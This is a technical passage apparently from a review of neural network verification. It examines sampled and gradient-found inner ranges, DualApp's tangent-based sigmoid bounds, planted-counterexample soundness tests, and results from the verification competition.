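Many-step search takes far more computation. With 200 steps and four restarts in each direction, the 500 hidden neurons of this network require 800,000 gradients. A verifier can avoid some of this work by skipping the first layer and any ReLU neuron whose outer range proves it stable.

Wu and colleagues found larger certified radii with gradient search than with sampling on 16 sigmoid networks, eight fully connected and eight convolutional. Half were trained on handwritten digits and half on images of clothing. Gradient search also took longer. Xue and colleagues also found larger radii with gradient search when they compared 1,000 samples with a single gradient step of 0.45ε, the length that had given the largest radii in their tests. However, their gradient search was faster than sampling on simple fully connected networks and slower only on complex convolutional ones.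 This fits the rule above, since their fully connected networks often have a few hundred neurons, while most of their convolutional networks have thousands.

The 2022 preprint contradicts itself about which method is better. Its introduction says that sampling is faster and gradient search more precise, which matches its experimental results. But its list of contributions says that sampling performs better in verification, and the section that presents the algorithms calls gradient search faster and less precise. The contradiction is probably an editing mistake. The published version has almost the same sentence about the algorithms but swaps the two methods, so it agrees with the introduction.

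The size of the first-layer ranges helps explain why gradient search outperformed sampling. A step of 0.45ε covers exactly 45% of the actual range of every first-layer neuron, several times the share that 1,000 samples cover with 784 inputs and normally distributed weights. In the second layer, the shorter step can give a much narrower range than a full step. For z₃ in the toy network, it gives [−20.2, 7.6], while a full step gives [−36, 12].

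DualApp's main comparisons with other verifiers all use the sampling version, so they don't show the larger radii that gradient search can give.

### Pushing random samples outward

Sampling and gradient search can also be combined by drawing a batch of random inputs, then using gradients to push each one towards more extreme outputs. Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, developed a method of this kind for control systems such as spacecraft. It estimates a *reachable set*, the set of all states a system can be in at a given time when its initial state, physical parameters and outside disturbances can vary within known limits. Their basic method draws random values for these quantities, simulates the system and takes the convex hull of the resulting states, the smallest convex set that contains them.

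A new sample that lands inside the hull adds nothing. Lew and Pavone therefore move the samples by gradient ascent on

L = (x − c)ᵀQ(x − c),

averaged over the time steps. Here x is the simulated state, c is the centre of the current hull and Q is the inverse of the samples' covariance matrix. The matrix Q rescales the distance so that directions in which the samples vary a lot don't dominate. After each step, the method moves any value that has left its limits back inside, simulates again and adds the new states to the old ones.

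For a single neuron with value z, L reduces to (z − c)²/v, where v is the variance of the sampled values. Its gradient is 2(z − c)/v times the gradient of z, so samples above the centre c move up and samples below it move down. The method is then a gradient search with many random starts, each searching in only one direction. For a whole layer, one batch can cover all the neurons, which avoids running two searches per neuron. But each sample then moves towards an unusual combination of values, which may not be where any particular neuron reaches its maximum. The batch also needs more samples than the layer has neurons, or the covariance matrix has no inverse.

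Lew and Pavone tested the method on a network with two hidden layers of 128 tanh neurons, trained to imitate a simple linear system with a four-dimensional state. Because the network's error was below 10⁻⁷, they could compute the true reachable sets from the linear system and measure how much of the sets' volume each method covered. Across 100 combinations of initial sets and control inputs, pushing the samples outward consistently covered more than random sampling, though both methods covered less over the ten time steps. On simpler linear systems, a single outward step made a large difference. For a spacecraft with a 13-dimensional state, they chose 100 samples and one outward step because adding more of either brought diminishing returns.

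Lew and Pavone prove that the basic method's estimate converges to the convex hull of the true set as the number of samples grows to infinity. They have no such guarantee for a finite number of samples, and the estimate can miss part of the set. If the true set isn't convex, the hull can also contain states that the system never reaches. This second problem doesn't arise for a single neuron, because a continuous function on a box takes every value between its minimum and its maximum.

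Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, tested how well this approach copes with more dimensions. They simulated robot arms with two, three and four links, whose states have four, six and eight dimensions, and measured the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets. This is the largest distance from any point of either set to the other set. They counted every simulated endpoint towards the sample budget. On a logarithmic plot of error against sample size, they fitted a straight line, and its slope determines how many times more samples it takes to halve the error:

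| State dimensions | Slope, uniform | Slope, pushed outward | Samples to halve the error, uniform | Samples to halve the error, pushed outward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.35 | 12 times as many | 7 times as many |
| 6 | −0.21 | −0.27 | 27 times as many | 13 times as many |
| 8 | −0.17 | −0.22 | 65 times as many | 23 times as many |

The outward push seems to improve the scaling as well as the constants, although Liu and colleagues conclude that it "improves constants but not the scaling". A better constant would shift the line without changing its slope, but their slopes are 26 to 34% steeper with the push. Pushed samples in eight dimensions even have a steeper slope than uniform samples in six. The slope still declines with dimension, even with the push. Liu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case the number of samples must grow exponentially with the dimension, but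 this theorem covers only independent samples, and pushed samples depend on one another.

The exponential growth comes from having to find the boundary of a set in every direction. A neuron's range has only two ends, and when the neuron is linear over the box, one gradient step each way finds both exactly, however many inputs there are.

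## What an inner range proves and what it does not

In the toy network, the five-step search found the whole range of z₃, [−36, 22], while the single gradient step found only [−36, 12]. Neither result shows whether its range is complete. Each consists of two inputs and the values the network computes on them, so an inner range proves only what follows from those two runs.

### What two inputs prove

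An input on which a neuron takes a given value is a *witness* for that value. An inner range has a witness for each end, and these two witnesses also prove that every value in between occurs. The input region is a box, so it contains the straight line between them, and the network is continuous, so the pre-activation takes every intermediate value somewhere on that line. To find an input for a particular value, one can repeatedly halve the line, each time keeping a half whose ends give values on either side of the target.

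So an inner range proves statements of the form "some input does this". It cannot prove "no input does this", because that is a claim about inputs nobody has run. With outer ranges it is the other way round. Take the inner range [−36, 16] that the four corners give for z₃, and the outer range [−36, 28] from interval propagation. Every statement in this table is true:

| Statement | Inner range proves it | Outer range proves it |
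|---|---|---|
| Some input gives z₃ = 10 | yes | no |
| z₃ can be both negative and positive | yes | no |
| No input gives z₃ > 30 | no | yes |
| Some input gives z₃ = 20 | no | no |
| No input gives z₃ > 25 | no | no |

The last two statements concern values between 16 and 28, where neither range settles anything.

Some verification problems have a disconnected input region or a discontinuous network. Ladner and colleagues describe competition properties that cover several separate boxes, and traffic sign classifiers that use the sign function, which jumps at zero. In these cases, an inner range proves only that the neuron can take the observed values.

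Rounding is another complication, since a pre-activation that is slightly positive on one computer may be slightly negative on another. In the 2026 competition, the organisers reran every submitted counterexample in a fixed software environment. They fully accepted a counterexample only if its input lay exactly inside the region and its outputs exactly violated the property. If the outputs fell short of violating the property by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted it still got its points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample against tools that had declared the property true.

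### Several neurons at once

The inner ranges of several neurons form a box that can contain combinations of values no input produces. In the toy network, the pairs (z₁, z₂) that occur fill a parallelogram of area 176. The box formed by the two actual ranges has area 12 · 28 = 336. The ranges that Marzari and colleagues got from 10,000 samples form a box of area 333, so almost half of that box is unreachable. For example, it contains the pair (6.9, −9), but z₁ reaches 6.9 only near the input corner (2, 3), where z₂ is about 6. If a layer has more neurons than the network has inputs, the reachable combinations have zero volume.

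It is therefore a mistake to propagate inner ranges through the next layer with interval arithmetic. From the sampled ranges, a₁ lies in [0, 6.97] and a₂ in [0, 17.98], which gives [−35.96, 27.88] for z₃. The upper end is well above the true maximum of 22, and the lower end is slightly above the true minimum of −36. This interval is neither an inner range nor an outer one, so it proves neither that z₃ reaches all these values nor that it stays within them. An inner range for a deeper neuron requires running real inputs through all the layers before it.

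### A lower bound that is false

Suppose a verifier takes the one-step range [−36, 12] for z₃ and builds its linear relaxation from it. The upper line then has slope 12/48 = 0.25 and intercept 36 · 12/48 = 9. The backward pass gives

f ≥ −2(0.25z₃ + 9) + z₄ = 2a₂ − 18.

The a₁ terms cancel and a₂ is never negative, so the verifier returns the bound f ≥ −18. But the input (2, 1.5) gives f = −33. At that input z₃ is 22, while the line reaches only 0.25 · 22 + 9 = 14.5. The line is 7.5 too low, and the weight of −2 doubles the error to 15.

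This is not a rare exception either, since f lies below −18 on about 10% of the box.

A range can also be too narrow without doing any visible harm. Keep the lower end at −36 and the first-layer ranges exact, and let the upper end u vary from 12 to 28. The computed lower bound on f is then

14 − 128u/(u + 36).

The lower bound is above the true minimum of −33 only if u is less than about 20.9. For u between 20.9 and 22, the range is still too narrow, but slack elsewhere in the relaxation keeps the bound valid. The sampled ranges from Marzari and colleagues, with u = 21.9, give a lower bound of −34.4, which happens to be correct. So a correct bound does not show that the method is valid. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem in DualApp by also checking the lines against the outer range.

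### A neuron that looks inactive

The second example has ten inputs, each between −1 and 1, and one ReLU:

f = 0.5 − ReLU(z), z = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ − 9.

The neuron is active only if the inputs add up to more than 9. Write yᵢ = 1 − xᵢ for the distance of each input from its upper limit. The condition becomes y₁ + … + y₁₀ < 1, which describes a small corner piece of volume 1/10!. The whole box has volume 2¹⁰, so the share of inputs that activate the neuron is

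1/(10! · 2¹⁰) ≈ 2.7 · 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 3 in 10 billion.

With 350,000 random samples, the chance that any of them activates the neuron is about 1 in 10,600. The largest sampled value of z is typically around −1.4, which looks safely below zero. The method of Marzari and colleagues treats a neuron as inactive if its largest sampled value is zero or less, and the relaxation replaces its output with 0. That leaves f = 0.5, so the verifier wrongly reports that f is positive everywhere. At the corner where every input is 1, z = 1 and f = −0.5.

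Statistical guarantees are weaker than a claim about every input, because they concern only most inputs or the probable size of the error. Here f is negative on only about 3 in 10 trillion inputs, but someone who wants to break the classifier does not pick inputs at random.

Other methods do much better on this neuron:

- Interval propagation gives z the range [−19, 1] and f the range [−0.5, 0.5], both exact.
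- Sampling only corners finds the right one with probability 1/1,024 per sample, so 1,000 samples succeed about 62% of the time. With 30 inputs and a threshold of 29, the probability per sample would be about one in a billion.
- A full gradient step on z finds the corner immediately, because every entry of the gradient is 1.

The gradient step has to target z, though. At the centre the ReLU is off, so the gradients of f and of any later neuron that depends on the inputs only through this ReLU are zero. Random restarts hardly help, because the search can move only from points where the neuron is already active, and only 3 in 10 billion starting points are. However, if the program records every neuron's value in every run, the search on z also finds f = −0.5.

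The competition entrant SobolBox declares a property true when its inner output range contains no violation. In 2026 the competition accepted 204 of these verdicts, meaning that no other tool submitted a valid counterexample. All but one of the 204 concerned networks with at most five inputs, where searching the region is comparatively easy. SobolBox drew two penalties, both on image-generating networks with five inputs. These may not have been for false claims of safety, because the organisers penalise both wrong answers and missing counterexamples.

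### Proving that a neuron is unstable

An inner range that contains both negative and positive values proves that a ReLU neuron is unstable. If sampling finds such a range, every sound method must also classify the neuron as unstable, a fact that Marzari and colleagues use in one of their proofs.

To find out whether a neuron is stable, a verifier may have to solve two exact optimization problems, one for each end of its range. Running the network on two inputs that give the neuron opposite signs makes both unnecessary, which can save a lot of time. Serra, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, use witnesses of this kind to shrink networks without changing what they compute. A neuron that is always off can be removed, and one that is always on can be merged into the next layer. They solve a single optimization problem for many neurons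 instead of testing each separately, and each input the solver finds can rule out many neurons at once. On networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, the median speedup over the previous method was 183-fold.

The number of unstable neurons a search finds depends on the search method. Take a neuron that is nearly linear over the box, with value c at the centre and a maximum change of H in either direction. It is unstable if |c| < H. With hundreds of inputs and normally distributed weights, 1,000 random samples cover about 8% of the range, so they include both signs only if |c| is below about 0.08H. If the values of c are spread evenly between −H and H, sampling finds about one unstable neuron in twelve, while one gradient step in each direction finds all of them.

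Compression only needs to know which neurons are stable, so it loses nothing by skipping the unstable ones. A verifier that skips them gives up tighter ranges, which help even when the neuron stays unstable, as with z₃ in the toy network. Skipping is still sound because the verifier keeps the old outer range.

### Finding counterexamples

If an inner range for the output includes a value that violates the property, its witness is a counterexample and verification ends. Most tools therefore try an attack before a proof. NNV first runs a fixed number of simulations. SuperSimple, an entrant that Ladner and colleagues describe as intentionally minimal, runs PGD and then tries two kinds of bound propagation, without branch and bound.

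SuperSimple's results show that a simple attack can find many counterexamples. In the main track, SuperSimple found 1,007, 85% as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but it proved only 544 properties, 27% as many. On the 60 questions about classifiers trained to be robust, each tool found 11 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN proved 27 properties and SuperSimple proved none.

Attacks can also guide the search for a proof. In branch and bound, a verifier can start with the parts of the problem where an attack comes closest to a violation. This may find a counterexample much sooner if the property is false, but the order matters little if the property is true, because the verifier then has to settle every part anyway. The result stays sound because the attack affects only the order, and each part still needs a proof from outer bounds. The competition tool ACT draws on several methods of this kind.

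Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *UR4NNV*, search with whole sets of points instead of single inputs. They describe the input region by its corners and carry these through the network as the vertices of a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Linear layers move the vertices exactly. At each ReLU that cuts the polytope in two, the algorithm does the following:

1. Choose one side at random and keep the vertices on it.
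2. Replace each vertex on the other side with a point where a line from it to a kept vertex crosses zero.
3. If the chosen side is the negative one, set that coordinate to zero for all vertices.

Unlike a box of inner ranges, the resulting polytope contains only combinations of values each of which some input produces.

In the toy network, the four corners of the input region give the (z₁, z₂) pairs (−5, 2), (−1, 18), (3, −10) and (7, 6). Suppose the algorithm chooses the positive side for z₁ and keeps (3, −10) and (7, 6). If it then chooses the negative side for z₂, it has to replace (7, 6). The line between the two points crosses z₂ = 0 at (5.5, 0), which is one of the candidate replacements. At that point a₁ = 5.5 and a₂ = 0, so z₃ is 22, z₄ is 11 and f is −33, the true minimum. If the algorithm had chosen the negative side for z₁, a₁ would be zero and f could not fall below zero. It therefore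 repeats the procedure many times with new random choices.

Liang and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Marabou, an exact solver that succeeded Reluplex, found counterexamples for 43 of 44 questions. UR4NNV found counterexamples for 39 of those 43 with a limit of one minute per run, though it had 20 runs per question and only one had to succeed. On the 36 questions about one property, UR4NNV took about 1,000 seconds, compared with 44,000 for Marabou. Running UR4NNV first and using Marabou only on the questions it left unresolved reduced the total time for all 44 by 79%.

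The paper also reports that three verifiers based on outer bounds decided none of the 44 questions. This comparison means little, because outer bounds alone can never show that a property is false, and only one of the 44 was true. A gradient attack would have been a more useful comparison, but Liang and colleagues did not include one. In the 2026 competition, 47 of the 186 ACAS Xu questions had counterexamples, and SuperSimple found counterexamples for 38 of those 47 with PGD, a gradient attack.

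The method also depends on having few inputs. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, but one with 784 has 2⁷⁸⁴, so for images the algorithm would have to start from a much smaller shape.

When UR4NNV finds no violation, it reports a "confidence level" that the property holds. This is the share of random test outputs that lie inside the convex hull of all the polytopes it has built. It was close to 80% for one property and around 40% for two others. Marabou found a counterexample to one of those two, so that property is false. The confidence level measures how much of the typical output the search has covered, not the probability that the property is true. Liang and colleagues call it a "preliminary reference" and recommend the method mainly for finding violations.

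### Measuring how loose an outer range is

The true upper end of a range lies between the inner and outer upper ends, so the outer end is too high by at most u_outer − u_inner. For z₃, interval propagation gives an outer end of 28 and the five-step search gives an inner end of 22, so the outer end is at most 6 too high. With α = 7/24, the outer end drops to 24.5, which is at most 2.5 too high. If the inner and outer ends are equal, both are exact.

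A poor search makes the outer range look looser than it is. The corners alone put z₃'s upper end at 16, which allows a slack of 12 when the real slack is 6. For a neuron with hundreds of inputs, where random samples cover perhaps a tenth of the range, comparing the inner and outer ranges would suggest that even an exact outer range is ten times too wide.

The same comparison can expose programming errors. If a single run of the network produces a value outside a supposedly guaranteed range, the guarantee is false. ACT automatically checks sampled runs against the computed bounds. With 50 random inputs, this check would catch the false bound of −18 with probability 99.5%. The ten-input example would almost certainly pass this check.

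### Training with estimates that prove nothing

Training does not need sound bounds, as long as a sound verifier checks the finished network. Networks trained on interval bounds, like those of Gowal and colleagues, are relatively easy to verify, but these bounds overestimate the worst case, and training against that overestimate reduces accuracy. Adversarial training instead uses inputs found by gradient attacks, and tends to produce networks that are more accurate but hard to verify.

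TAPS, a method from *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (2023), propagates intervals through the first part of the network, then runs a gradient attack on the second part, searching within the resulting box. The intervals overestimate the worst case and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel.

Splitting the toy network after its first layer shows why the result is not a bound of either kind. The intervals give a₁ in [0, 7] and a₂ in [0, 18]. The minimum of f in this box is −42, at the point (7, 0), which no input produces. This minimum is below the true minimum of −33 but closer to it than the −56 from intervals alone. A gradient search from the centre of the box, (3.5, 9), moves to (0, 0) and stops at f = 0, far above the true minimum.

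A later method, MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2024), drops the split. It computes one loss from a gradient attack and another from interval bounds, and trains on a weighted average of the two. The six robust classifiers in the 2026 competition come from this method. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the two that classify CIFAR-10 images with ε = 2/255:

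| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Proved robust | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The verifier left some images undecided, so its results don't show which network is more robust. The true share of robust images is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the second. At ε = 8/255, the verifier left fewer than 1.5% of images undecided but proved only about 35% robust.

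### Testing verifiers with planted counterexamples

A program that implements a sound method can still have bugs. As *DelBugV* (2023) explains, if two verifiers disagree, one of them must have produced a counterexample, and running the network on it shows which verifier is wrong.

A proof is hard to assess when only one verifier reports it and nobody can refute it. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the 2023 competition. Marabou reported that it had verified every question about a set of vision transformers, and no tool found a counterexample. The claims later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions in the vision transformer benchmark, while the next best tool managed 123. Again nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks under a scoring rule that cannot distinguish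 an excellent verifier from a faulty one.

Zhou and colleagues therefore built networks with counterexamples that only they knew about. They drew random inputs with random labels and picked a point near a random corner of the box around half of them. They then trained each network towards two conflicting goals:

- At the chosen point, the wrong label should win, but only by a small margin. A large margin would make the point easier for attacks to find.
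- Everywhere else in the box, the network should resist PGD attacks. To stop it from forgetting earlier attacks, each training step also used the perturbations from the previous 300 rounds.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked the networks with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. They kept only the counterexamples that survived, which were 206 of the 260 planted in 26 networks. Some of these networks have only ten inputs, so the size of the search space does not fully explain why the attacks failed. In the two networks they examined more closely, the average distance from a counterexample to a correctly classified point was less than 0.4% of ε.

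Any verifier that claims to have proved one of these 206 properties is wrong. The percentages that Zhou and colleagues report work out to the following numbers of false proofs:

| Verifier | False proofs |
|---|---|
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 |
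| PyRAT | 0 |

PyRAT and the newer Marabou do not support the two vision transformers, which account for 19 of the older Marabou's 29 errors. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both use the auto_LiRPA library. It mishandled average pooling, an operation that replaces each small patch of an image with its mean, whenever the distance between patches differed from their size. Either tool would have seemed to confirm the other's false proofs until the developers fixed the bug.

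The benchmark has been part of the annual competition ever since. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every property in that year's version was false. Publishing this weakened the test, because developers then knew that "verified" was never the right answer. The 2026 version has 60 questions and appears to mix true and false properties, since five tools each proved 14 of them. SuperSimple's PGD attack found no counterexamples, while PyRAT found 7, Vibecheck 39 and α,β-CROWN 45. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, which may have helped its tool, but Vibecheck comes from a different group.

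NeuralSAT drew eight penalties on these questions and α,β-CROWN one, though some or all of these may be for missing counterexamples.

A planted counterexample can show that a verifier is unsound, but a verifier that passes the test may still be unsound. The bug in auto_LiRPA was found only because some of the networks happened to use average pooling with unequal sizes. Having each verifier output a proof that a separate program can check would be more reliable, and Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

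## Using an inner range to choose sound linear bounds

The false bound of −18 in the toy network came from a line that was valid on the inner range but crossed the ReLU outside it. DualApp avoids this by using the inner range only to suggest a line. It keeps that line if the line is valid on the whole outer range and otherwise draws a different one. Poor samples can therefore loosen the bounds but not make them false.

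Using an inner range to choose bounds only helps with curved activation functions. Any upper line that is valid for a ReLU on the outer range must lie on or above the function at both ends of that range. It therefore lies on or above the straight line between those two points, which is the line CROWN already uses, so an inner range cannot improve on it. A sigmoid usually has many valid tangents, and none of them is the tightest everywhere, so an inner range can help choose among them.

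### How slack builds up

Both DualApp papers use a small sigmoid network as their example. The ranges they print fit the following formulas, where σ is the sigmoid and both inputs vary over [−1, 1]:

x₃ = x₁ + x₂, x₄ = x₁ − x₂

x₅ = 3σ(x₃) + σ(x₄), x₆ = 2σ(x₃) − σ(x₄)

y₁ = σ(x₅) − σ(x₆), y₂ = −2σ(x₅) + σ(x₆)

Wu and colleagues compare the actual ranges with those from linear bounds:

| Value | Actual range | Outer range | Excess width |
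|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ and x₄ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | 0% |
| x₅ | [0.857, 3.142] | [0.684, 3.304] | 15% |
| x₆ | [−0.266, 1.266] | [−0.432, 1.429] | 21% |
| y₁ | [0.127, 0.392] | [0.039, 0.495] | 72% |
| y₂ | [−1.301, −0.924] | [−1.394, −0.746] | 72% |

The first layer has no slack because x₃ and x₄ are linear functions of the inputs. The lines around σ(x₃) and σ(x₄) add some slack to x₅ and x₆. The lines in the next layer must cover these wider ranges, so they fit less tightly. With a different choice of tangents, the excess falls from 21% to 17% for x₆ and from 72% to 49% for y₂.

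Xue and colleagues measured the same effect on 50,000 networks of this shape with different weights and input regions, using the line-drawing rules of four other verifiers. The outputs' ranges were mostly 50% to 100% too wide, and more than a tenth were over 300% too wide. They also report an excess of over 400% for all four hidden neurons, including x₃ and x₄. That can't be right for the pre-activations of x₃ and x₄, because their outer ranges are exact whatever the weights. They call these ranges precise when they return to the example.

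Two theorems in the published version describe how ranges and lines affect each other:

- Tighter lines in one layer give narrower outer ranges in the next.
- For any pair of lines that is valid on a wide range, some pair on a narrower range is at least as tight.

The second theorem needs almost no proof, since the old lines are still valid on the narrower range, but the preprint's proof is wrong. It lowers the upper line by as much as the function's maximum falls, which can put part of the line below the curve. For example, when the range narrows from [−2, 2] to [−1, 1], the sigmoid's maximum falls by 0.15. Lowering the tangent at z = 2 by that much puts it at 0.63 when z = 1, where the sigmoid is 0.73. The published proof lowers the line by no more than the smallest gap between it and the curve.

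Neither theorem involves an inner range. The case for using one depends on another theorem in the preprint, about the point where the upper line touches the curve. If the function is concave beyond u_actual, the tangent at u_actual is at least as tight over the whole actual range as the tangent at any point further right. Because u_actual is unknown, DualApp uses u_inner instead. But u_inner is to the left of u_actual, where the theorem does not cover tangents.

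### Choosing the point of contact

The line that touches σ at a point t is

T(z) = σ(t) + σ′(t)(z − t),

where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. The sigmoid is convex for negative z and concave for positive z, so a tangent at a positive t lies above the curve for all positive z. Further left it may cut through the curve. If the outer range includes negative values, it is enough to check the line at l_outer. Between l_outer and 0 the sigmoid lies below the straight line joining its values at those two points. A tangent that is above the sigmoid at both points is therefore above it everywhere in between.

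The height of the tangent at l_outer rises as t moves right. So there is a smallest valid point of contact, d, where the tangent just passes through the curve's left end:

σ(d) + σ′(d)(l_outer − d) = σ(l_outer).

This equation has no simple closed-form solution, but a few steps of bisection solve it accurately enough. If l_outer is zero or more, the function is concave on the whole range, so every tangent is a valid upper line.

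DualApp's upper line touches the curve at u_inner if u_inner is greater than d, and at d otherwise, where d is the positive point whose tangent passes through the curve's left end, (l_outer, σ(l_outer)). The lower line touches the curve at l_inner if l_inner is less than d′, and at d′ otherwise, where d′ is the negative point whose tangent passes through the curve's right end, (u_outer, σ(u_outer)).

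Sometimes no tangent will do and the chord between the ends of the outer range is the best possible line, as it is for the upper side of a ReLU. To recognise these cases, DualApp compares the chord's slope,

k = (σ(u_outer) − σ(l_outer)) / (u_outer − l_outer),

with the slopes of the sigmoid at the two ends. It takes this division into cases from the verifier DeepCert, by Wu and Zhang, in *Tightening Robustness Verification of Convolutional Neural Networks with Fine-Grained Linear Approximation*.

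| Slopes at the ends | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| σ′(l_outer) < k < σ′(u_outer) | tangent at min(l_inner, d′) | chord |
| σ′(l_outer) > k > σ′(u_outer) | chord | tangent at max(u_inner, d) |
| both less than k | tangent at min(l_inner, d′) | tangent at max(u_inner, d) |

The first row applies when the range is mostly negative, the second when it is mostly positive, and the third when it extends far enough in both directions. The slopes at the two ends cannot both exceed k, because the sigmoid is steepest in the middle.

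For example, a neuron might have outer range [−2, 3] and inner range [−1, 1.5]. The chord has slope 0.167, while the sigmoid has slope 0.105 at the left end and 0.045 at the right, so both lines are tangents. For the upper line, d is about 0.92. The inner end, 1.5, is greater than d, so DualApp uses the tangent at 1.5. At z = 0, where the sigmoid is 0.5, this tangent has height 0.59, while the tangent at the outer end, 3, would have height 0.82.

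For the lower line, d′ is about −1.26. The inner end, −1, is greater than d′, so the tangent there is not a valid lower bound. At z = 3 that tangent has height 1.06, above the sigmoid's 0.95. DualApp uses the tangent at −1.26 instead.

In the example network, x₃ and x₄ already have exact ranges, so inner ranges can only help with x₅ and x₆. If the search finds the true upper end of x₆'s range, 1.266, the upper line touches the curve there instead of at 1.429. At x₆ = 0.5, this reduces the gap between the line and the curve from 0.039 to 0.026. Xue and colleagues report that the overestimation falls by 9.74% for y₁ but only 0.27% for y₂.

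### The soundness proof and a probable misprint

Under the rule above, every line is valid on the outer range, so DualApp is sound. But both papers print a different fallback for the upper line, in which the tangent at d passes through the curve at l_inner, not l_outer.

That printed rule can give false bounds. Suppose the outer range is again [−2, 3], but the inner range is [−1, 0.4]. The tangent that passes through the curve at −1 touches it at about 0.49. Since 0.4 is less than 0.49, the rule uses this tangent as the upper bound. But at z = −2 the tangent has height 0.03 and the sigmoid is 0.12, so the tangent is not an upper bound. The correct fallback is the tangent that meets the curve at −2 and touches it at 0.92.

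The mistake affects both the fallback and the test for accepting u_inner, because d is the threshold in that test. If the inner range were [−1, 0.6], the printed formula would accept the tangent at 0.6, since 0.6 is greater than 0.49. That tangent has height 0.05 at z = −2, which is also too low.

The published version includes a proof that the method is sound, but the proof covers only the upper chord in the first row of the table and describes the other lines as "similar". That chord depends only on the outer range, so the proof omits every line that uses the inner range and leaves unclear which endpoint is meant. The convexity argument above would cover the omitted lines in a few sentences.

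Other parts of the papers suggest a misprint. Both describe the second case as the mirror image of the first, and the lower line in the first case correctly uses u_outer. The introduction to the published version also says that if the candidate line fails, DualApp defines a bound on the original outer range. The preprint writes l_L for the lower end of the inner range and l_U for the lower end of the outer one, so a single wrong letter could have caused the error. The published version, which uses longer subscripts, would then have copied it.

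A misprint is therefore much more likely than a mistake in the method. Wu and colleagues released their code, and only the code can show which endpoint the experiments used. If it follows the printed formula, the certified radii in both papers may be too large. The difference would matter even in the first layer. The outer range is exact there, so some real input reaches l_outer, but with hundreds of inputs, the l_inner found by random sampling is far from l_outer.

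Both versions also say that their approach ensures the soundness of individual neurons "statistically", in contrast to methods that fit lines to samples and then use global optimization to make the lines valid. The word is misleading, because DualApp's soundness does not depend on the samples if it checks each line correctly against the outer range. If it doesn't, neither version gives a probability that the lines are valid.

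### Comparisons with other verifiers

The published paper's main comparison of certified radii covers 16 sigmoid networks, ten convolutional and six fully connected. For each network, Xue and colleagues chose 100 random images and found each image's certified radius with a 15-step binary search. DualApp used 1,000 random samples per image.

The comparison covers four other tools, which differ in how they choose a tangent:

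- NeWise uses tangents at the ends of the outer range.
- VeriNet minimizes the area between line and curve, which often means touching near the middle of the range.
- DeepCert and RobustVerifier use a tangent parallel to the opposite line.

Xue and colleagues reimplemented the four rules inside DualApp. This makes the comparison fairer, since differences in the rest of the software don't affect the results. However, the comparison covers only the rules for drawing lines, not the complete tools. VeriNet, for example, also uses branch and bound.

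DualApp had the largest average radius on all 16 networks. The published average improvement, 10.64%, is the mean over all 64 comparisons. Broken down by competitor, the published results give:

| Compared with | Average gain | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeWise | 7.2% | 1.9% | 23.0% |
| DeepCert | 7.5% | 0.2% | 30.0% |
| VeriNet | 6.4% | 0.5% | 29.4% |
| RobustVerifier | 21.4% | 3.0% | 66.5% |
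| The best of the four on each network | 3.4% | 0.2% | 19.4% |

RobustVerifier raises the average a lot. The last row is the best measure of what DualApp adds, because someone who already had the other four rules could run all of them and keep the largest radius. The average in that row would be 2.3% without one eight-layer convolutional network.

The gain over VeriNet also depends on the type of network, averaging 9% on the convolutional networks but only 2% on the fully connected ones. This may be because the samples cover different fractions of the neurons' ranges. In a fully connected image network, 1,000 samples cover about a tenth of a first-layer neuron's range, so u_inner is close to the middle of the range, where VeriNet's line often touches anyway. A first-layer neuron in these convolutional networks depends on only a 3 × 3 patch of the image, and 1,000 samples typically cover more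 than half of its range.

The small gains on fully connected networks are also weak evidence that the code uses the correct endpoint. If DualApp drew its upper lines through such narrow sampled ranges and ignored the rest of the outer range, it would probably beat VeriNet by much more than 2%.

The preprint lists a seventeenth network, an eight-layer convolutional one trained on images of clothing. On this network NeWise had the larger radius, 0.1455 against 0.1412 for DualApp, a difference of 3%. The published version omits this network and states that DualApp outperforms the other tools in all cases. Including it would still raise the average gain from 10.6% to 11.4%, because DualApp beat the other three tools on it by 13% to 71%.

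The preprint reports results for 16 tanh and arctan networks. DualApp's radius was 21% to 43% larger than NeWise's, but never more than 3.3% larger than VeriNet's. The published version has more of these results in its appendix, but at least one of the tables there contains a copying error, because six rows for networks trained on clothing images are identical in the sigmoid and arctan tables, down to the running times.

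A separate experiment compares DualApp with two complete verifiers, α,β-CROWN and ERAN, on 24 public sigmoid and tanh networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Half are fully connected and half convolutional, and some were trained to resist gradient attacks. Xue and colleagues counted how many of the first 100 test images each tool could verify at each of several fixed values of ε, rather than searching for the largest radius.

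The abstract claims improvements of 100% to 1,000% on this measure, but percentages can mislead when the competing tool verifies very few images. The largest improvement in the text, 5,600% over ERAN, must be 57 images instead of one. On one sigmoid network for MNIST, DualApp verified 12.79% more images than α,β-CROWN at ε = 0.04, which works out to 97 instead of 86, and 244% more at ε = 0.06.

These are still large differences. Average running times were similar for DualApp and α,β-CROWN, while ERAN was slower:

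| Networks | DualApp | α,β-CROWN | ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|
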